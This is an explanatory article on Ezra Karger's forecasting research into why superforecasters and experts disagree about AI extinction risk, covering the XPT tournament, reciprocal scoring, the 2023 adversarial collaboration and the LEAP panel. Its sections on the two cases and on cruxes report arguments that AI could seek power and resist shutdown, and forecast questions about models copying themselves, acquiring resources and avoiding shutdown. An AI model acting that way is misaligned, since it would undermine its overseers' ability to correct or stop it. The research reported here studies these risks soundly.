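# Ezra Karger's work on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

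## Ezra Karger and the 2022 tournament that measured the disagreement

In 2022 a group of AI experts gave a median estimate of a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A group of superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38%. Both numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October of that year. Participants argued online about threats to humanity, and part of the prize money went to those who argued best. Afterward, the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and his colleagues have since tried to explain that gap and to find out whose number deserves more trust.

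### How an economist came to measure extinction risk

After college, while working in consulting, Karger spent much of a year answering questions about world politics for the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament. The US government funded the tournament to find out how accurate pooled forecasts from the public could be. Karger became a superforecaster. In a long podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he credited this partly to following the news obsessively and partly to baseball, which taught him not to be too upset when unlikely things happened. He began doing research with Tetlock around 2018 or 2019, and now runs FRI with him and Josh Rosenberg. He is also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he studies how government policies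 affect children and households.

The XPT began with a grant application that Karger and Tetlock wrote in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. Many people cited the table, though it held one man's opinions on several fields. After COVID-19 arrived, some people said they had expected it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts believed about such risks but found only limited efforts, including a poll that people at a conference had filled in quickly. "Risk from AI" could also mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the team spent about six months writing definitions before asking anyone for estimates.

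Karger modeled the project on work from his day job at the Federal Reserve, where economists track what people expect inflation to be. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly collected predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Such a survey can be useful even when it is wrong, because it gives people a common place to start an argument and a record of how opinion moves. Karger wanted the same thing for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He told Rodriguez that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops talk as if these risks are large enough to matter but seldom give the figure they are starting from. With a public set of reference probabilities, a person could at least say that she is more worried than these experts, or less, and explain what she thinks they missed. Karger thought both of his groups might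 be wrong in the same direction, so the truth would not necessarily lie between them.

Unlike inflation forecasts, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't yet be checked. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so anyone can go back and see which forecasters did well. If humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts.

### Reciprocal scoring

Ordinary tournaments encourage honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is the usual one. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* takes a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If she believes the true chance is *q*, she expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty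 of 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.13 if she exaggerates to 30%.

The formula requires a known outcome, and the outcome of a question about 2100 won't be known for decades. Karger said it is hard to make people care about winning $10 in 2100. A few months before the XPT opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

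Their substitute was reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had set out the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that work independently. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer, and her prize shrinks with the square of the distance between her prediction and that median. Suppose the question is the chance of human extinction by 2100 and the other team's median is 2%. A forecaster who predicted 3% is off by one percentage point and one who predicted 6% is off by four, so the second forecaster's squared error is sixteen times as large. The organiser can pay them both as soon as both teams have answered.

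Karger and colleagues argue that this draws out beliefs about extinction, and not just beliefs about other people, because the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to do the careful work oneself. They give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Any matching set of answers is stable, even three 0s, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her, and 500 million becomes the only stable outcome. This assumes that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

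The paper also has a more formal version. A forecaster spends effort *e*, at a cost *C(e)*, to get a noisy signal θᵢ of the true value θ, and then submits a forecast *f*. Her payoff is

$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

where α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects the others to say:

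$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i]+\pi\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

If everyone's signals are unbiased, her own signal is her best guess at both quantities, and she reports it. A bigger prize gives her more reason to get a more precise signal.

Almost everything here depends on the forecasters being unbiased. If the members of a team share an error, the money goes to whoever reproduces it most exactly. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with good records are unlikely to share one. Private information raises a similar problem, because a forecaster who alone has read some obscure article has a reason to leave it out of her answer. They reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Both replies are weaker for AI in 2100 than for next year's elections,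 because superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a year or two, and what an AI researcher knows may be the kind of thing that a whole team of generalists misses together.

The experimental support is good but limited. In June 2021 the team recruited 1,479 people online, kept 1,284 after applying exclusion rules set in advance, and asked them ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. It randomly assigned them to three groups. The Brier group could win $100 prizes for accuracy under the Brier rule. The reciprocal group could win the same prizes for coming close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The lottery group was entered in a lottery regardless of accuracy. On the main measure, a standardised error (lower is better), the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal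 group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61). The 17 superforecasters scored −0.87 on the main measure.

Participants in that experiment, though, predicted the forecasts of an outside panel, rather than working as two teams predicting each other's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of methods for questions with no checkable answer, classes the set-up as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth. Ordinary people forecast about as well when asked to predict superforecasters' forecasts as when asked to predict the outcomes themselves, on questions less than a month from resolving. We can only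 guess whether the same holds over 78 years.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a post on the tournament's biological forecasts that Williams wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). (FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an index page for a series of posts, reverses the two numbers.) The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They had either received the label in the original research or done very well in the company's later tournaments.

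Experts were harder to define. The team wrote to academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research staff then used work histories and publications to judge who was an expert in which field, and chose more people for AI than for other fields because the tournament had more AI questions. Some fields had few experts, with 14 on biological risk and about ten on nuclear weapons. Karger calls the group a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months on the exercise, and does not present it as representative of expert opinion in general.

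Everyone had to forecast the main risks, for most of them at 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. The work went through four stages:

1. Each participant gave forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds had to deal with each other's arguments, and asked for revisions again.
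4. Each team saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise a last time.

At every stage participants also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers had asked for explanations that would change other people's minds, and they gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments teammates voted most useful. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For the long-run questions, it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own belief, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would each say, and only the two predictions could earn money.

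Despite all the work on incentives, the headline figures of 3% and 0.38% come from answers on which no money depended. Karger used these answers because he wanted numbers comparable to those from earlier surveys of experts on existential risk, which had simply asked people what they thought. He also believed the reciprocal method still needed a good deal of research. As far as anyone can tell, the answers were sincere.

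### What the two groups forecast

The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and it defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median chances of extinction by 2100, as Karger gave them to Rodriguez and Harris:

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
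| AI | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same | about 1 |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields. Later in the same interview, Karger mistakenly gives the figures for AI as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for all causes combined.

The two groups' estimates were closer in relative terms for catastrophe than for extinction. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2%. That is a gap of ten percentage points, though, compared with less than three for extinction caused by AI.

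Which comparison matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the damage, so an eightfold higher probability makes prevention worth eight times as much. The economist Matt Clancy ran into this problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), where his results depended heavily on which group's XPT forecasts he used. A government that wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% needs to look at the absolute probability instead. It has already met that goal if the superforecasters are right, but has to cut the risk by more than half if the experts are.

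Before the tournament, Karger thought experts might give higher figures than superforecasters for every risk, perhaps because they are worse at handling small probabilities. The last row of the table shows that their figures for natural extinction were no higher. This agreement shows that experts will use a base rate when one exists, and the long record of asteroid strikes provides one. AI has no such record, and without a base rate both groups could still be poor judges of small probabilities. The disagreement also extended beyond AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2023 summary, reports that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks as well.

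The absolute probabilities in the table are less reliable than they look. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. When the researchers showed members of the public a list of rare events with their known odds, the median fell to one in 30 million. As of 2024, the team had not tried this on the experts or the superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a weaker effect on both groups, though it could still be large.

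In the paid predictions, participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower risks themselves. Clancy reports that the most accurate fifth of superforecasters on this test put extinction from all causes at 0.4%, against 7% for the least accurate fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy interprets this to mean that the people who best understood the other side's arguments concluded that the risk was lower. That is possible, but the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. The median forecasts were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so someone at 32% who expects others to agree will miss by a wide margin, while someone at 0.1% who makes the same mistake will miss the superforecasters' median by only about a point.

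### Why so few minds changed

At the first stage, before anyone had seen anyone else's answer, AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the last stage, after four months of discussion, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, by about a quarter, and so moved further from the experts' original figure.

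Karger puts little weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they are not, because the forecasters had spent months on the same teams. He also pointed out that news during those months, rather than the superforecasters, may have moved the experts.

According to figures from the report that a reader quoted under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. A median can fall by half because people change their minds or because those with higher forecasts leave. Karger accepted that this was "a big problem" for measuring how beliefs changed. He did not think it undermined the overall figures, since the people who stayed hardly moved and he believed those who left would hardly have moved either. The first claim rests on data, but the second is a guess, because nobody collected the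 final views of those who left. Williams reports a partial check for the biological risks, where the number of specialists answering fell from 14 to 7. The direction of the changes stayed the same when the analysts looked only at people who had answered both surveys, though one or two answers can easily shift a median of seven.

None of this casts doubt on the disagreement itself, because the private first-round forecasts were made before any of the later attrition and show a wider gap than the final ones.

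In *Forecasting existential risks*, the full report of nearly 800 pages, Karger and colleagues (2023) documented "minimal convergence of beliefs" and treated this failure of persuasion, rather than the gap itself, as the project's most puzzling scientific result. If two reasonable people exchange evidence for months and still disagree, each should suspect they have missed something and shift their view. The participants barely shifted, even though they could earn money by being persuasive.

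In 2024 Karger said that he had hoped for more and had come to think the task was harder than he first believed. He thought the format was partly to blame, because everything happened in writing on a website, with no required calls and nobody assigned to notice when two people were stuck and find out why. He had read the debates as they happened. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would stall. He said some conversations were excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Participants who commented on the announcement had similar memories. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the forecaster had forgotten the question, and that teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

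In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a more psychological answer. They argue that the result is puzzling only if one pictures the participants as ideal reasoners who weigh all the evidence. It is less so if they were ordinary people looking for evidence that they were right, on questions too distant for them ever to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where their forecasts could soon be checked, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

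Both observations concern the worried side, but both sides failed to change their minds. The first observation also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI's effects to grow exponentially should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, because the early part of such a curve looks nearly flat. Karger made a similar point in the interview. He expected the first resolved questions to settle little because it is very hard to tell, near the start of the line, which kind of line it is.

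## Why the two groups disagree: the concerned case, the sceptical case and four explanations

Both groups in the XPT expected AI to keep advancing. AI experts expected an AI system to have a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and superforecasters expected this by 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers with little human help by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. Those gaps of 12 to 14 years are small for two groups whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight.

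The two groups were much further apart on what such systems would do to the economy. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts gave a 25% chance that world output will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Such growth isn't harmful in itself, but people who expect it think capable AI will change the world abruptly, while people who don't may expect businesses and regulators to absorb the same AI gradually. Karger saw this as a key reason the groups disagreed about risk.

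### The two cases

Both sides set out their reasons most fully in a follow-up project that Josh Rosenberg led in 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report what 22 participants, half worried about AI and half sceptical, considered the best arguments on each side.

The concerned participants first pointed to the speed of AI progress. One estimated that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years, and that rising spending added another factor of ten. They also thought that alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, was hard, since many competent people had worked on it with little success. A misaligned AI could, in their view, be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so very different systems might all come to seek power and resist shutdown,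 which is called instrumental convergence. They expected companies and governments to deploy such systems anyway, because those that held back would fall behind. Their historical model was the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

The sceptics replied that extinction by 2100 requires a long series of events. Someone has to build a superintelligent AI, it has to gain physical power and have goals incompatible with human survival, every attempt to control it has to fail, and it then has to reach people scattered across the planet. They thought killing everyone would be extremely hard even for an AI that could kill a great many people. They expected developers to make progress on alignment, and one argued that AI experts underrate "very good but not perfect guardrails". In the XPT, the less worried forecasters also expected regulation or limits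 on data to slow AI progress. Most of all, the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments that weren't supported by real cases. They still did not think the danger was trivial. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Each side thinks the other's outcome requires many things to happen together. If extinction requires six independent steps, each with a one-in-three chance, its probability is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. If survival instead requires six independent safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to what the sceptics and the concerned participants actually forecast. Much therefore depends on whether one treats survival or disaster as the default outcome.

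### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Karger worked on it but gives Rosenberg most of the credit.

The 11 sceptics came from the XPT, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the team wanted people who would put the risk above 10% and could argue well for that view. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and the team found others among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The two groups therefore differ in more than expertise, and the team chose them because they disagreed.

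The question was also broader than in the XPT. An "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. After the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

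Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to the growing response of governments and the public to AI risk after GPT-4's release that spring. Only one cited a reason closer to the debate itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the remaining gap was not just about whether a few people would survive.

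### Poor engagement

Some XPT participants complained that others had barely engaged, or had not argued with an open mind. Karger replied that critics can say this of any study, because people could always have spent more time, and that the XPT had drawn more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier work on these risks. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that participants engaged enough.

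The 2023 project tested this more directly. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator present, and both had to summarise the other's view. In the final survey, each group's account of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other group had written.

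Karger concluded that poor engagement does not explain the dispute. He saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000. Rosenberg and colleagues more cautiously call their evidence moderate, which seems right. A person can summarise an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it persuasive, and the concerned participants spent less than half as much time as the sceptics. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides still thought the other had misunderstood them. Misunderstanding may explain part of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, but probably not all of it.

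### Different short-run expectations

If the groups disagreed only about what AI will do in the next few years, they would come to agree as they saw what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether this growth will happen, so by 2030 they will mostly agree about extinction too.

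The participants and the research team came up with about 250 candidate cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's view of the larger risk. The team selected a few dozen, most of them resolving by 2030, and asked participants how likely each event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened. It then ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a person expects the answer to change her larger forecast. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the crux event. The value is

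$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C),\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U\mid\neg C),\,P(U)\big)$$

where *D* measures how far a new belief *q* lies from an old belief *p*:

$$D(q,p)=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The logarithms give changes between very small probabilities more weight than simple subtraction would.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% if a certain event occurred, but gives that event only a 1% chance. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate slightly, to about 0.091%, if the event does not occur. She therefore has a 1% chance of moving by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of moving by less than 0.01, so the average size of the change is less than 0.02 points. On the logarithmic scale, learning whether the event occurs is worth about 1.8% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

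Those were the sceptics' actual median answers on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This table gives each group's medians for that question and four others that mattered to at least one group:

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | AI risk if it does: concerned | AI risk if it does: sceptics |
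|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds replication, resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

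The first row is very different from the case of Alice and Bob. The groups disagree about whether the evaluator will find these abilities, but they would still be 24 points apart if it did. This was still the best crux for bringing them together, because a yes would worry the sceptics and a no would reassure the concerned. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the team expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In December 2026 the deadline is still four years away, and evidence that models can copy themselves or hack would not be enough for a yes, which requires all three abilities.

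Several things limit how much any single crux could reduce the disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise her estimate to 1%, so the sceptics were bound to expect small changes. The years to 2030 are also less than a tenth of the period in question. And the two sides may picture the same event differently. Told only that an AI had resisted shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine it technically meeting the criteria of a test. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, adds that if one question could greatly reduce a disagreement, the disagreement would already be smaller. That does not follow, since Alice and Bob have such a question and are still 39 points apart.

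Some popular topics made no difference to the median participant in either group, who would not change their estimate on learning whether US growth had averaged 4% a year, whether the government required testing before release, or whether AI had become a partisan issue. These were ten-minute forecasts, though, and the wording of some questions may explain the lack of change. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but neither would have changed its estimate on learning that four peer-reviewed papers had demonstrated it, in part because some participants thought such demonstrations were easy to produce.

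Of the questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. The sceptics would respond to superforecasters, and the median sceptic would not respond at all to alignment researchers. The concerned participants would respond mainly to alignment researchers and somewhat to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that when people whose reasoning one trusts change their minds, it suggests that something surprising has happened. That is sensible, but it means the same event could convince one group without changing the other's view, and it doesn't identify what the surprising thing would be.

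Karger said he was saddest about the failure of this explanation, though he did not rule it out entirely. Participants considered one event at a time, because 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers. Several surprises in the same direction might change people's forecasts much more than any one of them. But we can't just add up the effects, since the events are likely to occur together. If a sceptic has already accepted that AI is advancing fast, a third sign of fast progress may not change her forecast much. It is also unclear how well people predict their own changes of mind.

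### Looking for better questions

The small effects could also mean that the team had asked the wrong questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a more systematic way of finding good questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, forming a branching tree. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

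The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It was 6.3% as informative to the superforecasters as an oracle would be. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic powers away from many people, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Other questions concerned revenue from deep learning, AI systems that sought power until their developers had to disable them, and pathogens capable of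 causing extinction. The most informative of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

Interviews produced better questions, but even the best left most of the uncertainty unresolved. The ranking also reflects what eight mostly sceptical forecasters found informative. In a small comparison, experts cared more about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI, while superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm. All the experts in the study were worried and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of already being worried.

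### Different long-run expectations

Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, but the sceptics' was 2450.

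The sceptics thus expected about 350 years to pass between AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work and AI that is in charge. Some argued that physical abilities would lag behind and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. According to Karger, the sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but that coordinated human decisions or high costs would keep it from wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

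The two groups' forecasts are close over the next 1,000 years. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of a set of very bad outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concluded that both groups worry about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come. On this reading, the sceptics think humanity has centuries to prepare for a problem that the concerned group expects within decades.

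The agreement may be less complete than those numbers suggest, because the team changed the list of outcomes as well as the time limit, adding the loss of half the population and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. Karger reported that the sceptics were more inclined than the concerned group to expect low well-being if powerful AI arrives and humanity survives to 2100. A good deal of their 30% could therefore reflect low well-being without extinction. Timing explains much of the dispute, but the groups may also fear different outcomes. A forecast for the year 3000 is also much better evidence of a person's general outlook than of what will happen.

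### Different worldviews

The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the fate of other species and put more trust in theoretical arguments. These habits of thought would affect forecasts on many subjects besides AI.

In the XPT, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, which offers some support for this idea. Karger suggested that people who worry about all three may see the world as fragile in general, while others see it as resilient. He also gave a more ordinary explanation: someone who expects AI to help people build biological weapons, or to make nuclear war more likely, has good reason to raise all three estimates. He did not think the data could distinguish a correct belief that the risks are linked from simple optimism or pessimism.

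The sceptics' other leading cruxes fit the idea of a resilient world, since each is a development that would show that something they had thought robust could break. They would worry more if a panel of top superforecasters became confident that a technology capable of killing everyone would exist by 2100, or if an AI had deliberately swung a democratic election.

Karger thinks significant evidence supports both different long-run expectations and different worldviews as explanations, but he admits that the worldview explanation is much harder to test. Most of the evidence for it comes from researchers' reading of the debates, and "worldview" can become a label for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for. The two explanations also overlap, since a person who assumes that the world changes slowly will naturally choose a date like 2450. To separate them, Karger wanted to ask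 about something unrelated to AI, such as how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If those who fear AI also think the world came closer to catastrophe than the sceptics do, the disagreement probably began before either group had thought much about AI.

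## How the disagreement stands in 2026: the expert panel and the economic forecasts

In June 2025, FRI began surveying a new, larger group of people about AI every month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected general AI slightly sooner than its experts did and thought a serious AI accident was more likely. It is much less clear whether the two groups have also moved closer on the chance of a catastrophe.

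### From a tournament to a panel

LEAP started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, which avoids several of the XPT's problems. Karger is the paper's corresponding author.

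The XPT's experts were a convenience sample, but for LEAP the team first listed the kinds of people policymakers would likely consult, including highly cited AI researchers, economists who publish on technology, staff at companies that build leading models, and researchers at policy institutes. It then weighted the answers to make the respondents resemble the people on its original lists. The weighting left the main results unchanged, but it can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the team's extended lists had completed a survey. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the panel still has too many of them.

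The XPT also required a lot of work from its participants, and half the experts dropped out. A LEAP survey takes the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. FRI plans to run the surveys for at least three years and repeat earlier questions, so it can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. People leave LEAP too. The panel had 399 members at launch, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and its partial repeat nine months later.

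In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts varied little by type of expert. Murphy and colleagues compared the four types in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

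### The dispute over one question

One question in the first survey described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which FRI initially reported as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

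The probability a panelist gives to rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid", as the pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, following an objection by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. Her best prediction of the share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If she had the same expectations of her colleagues but predicted a share of 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

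It is also unclear how many people did this arithmetic. titotal suspects that many instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had done so. FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Karger and his colleagues defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so FRI could not score a direct question, but it can count votes. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. That is fair, since this was one of 18 questions, but it was also the closest to what most readers wanted to know. titotal suggested asking for both a direct probability and a prediction of the vote, which would have avoided the confusion without making the survey much longer.

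Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expects less than that has no scenario to choose, and the list may lead others to think that fast progress is normal.

### Dates and impact

FRI repeated one of its first questions in the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and added new ones about timing. It asked about harm in the ninth, from 19 May to 10 June. The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

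| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 (up 0.20) | 7.89 (up 0.39) | 7.25 (up 0.07) |
| Year general AI arrives, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
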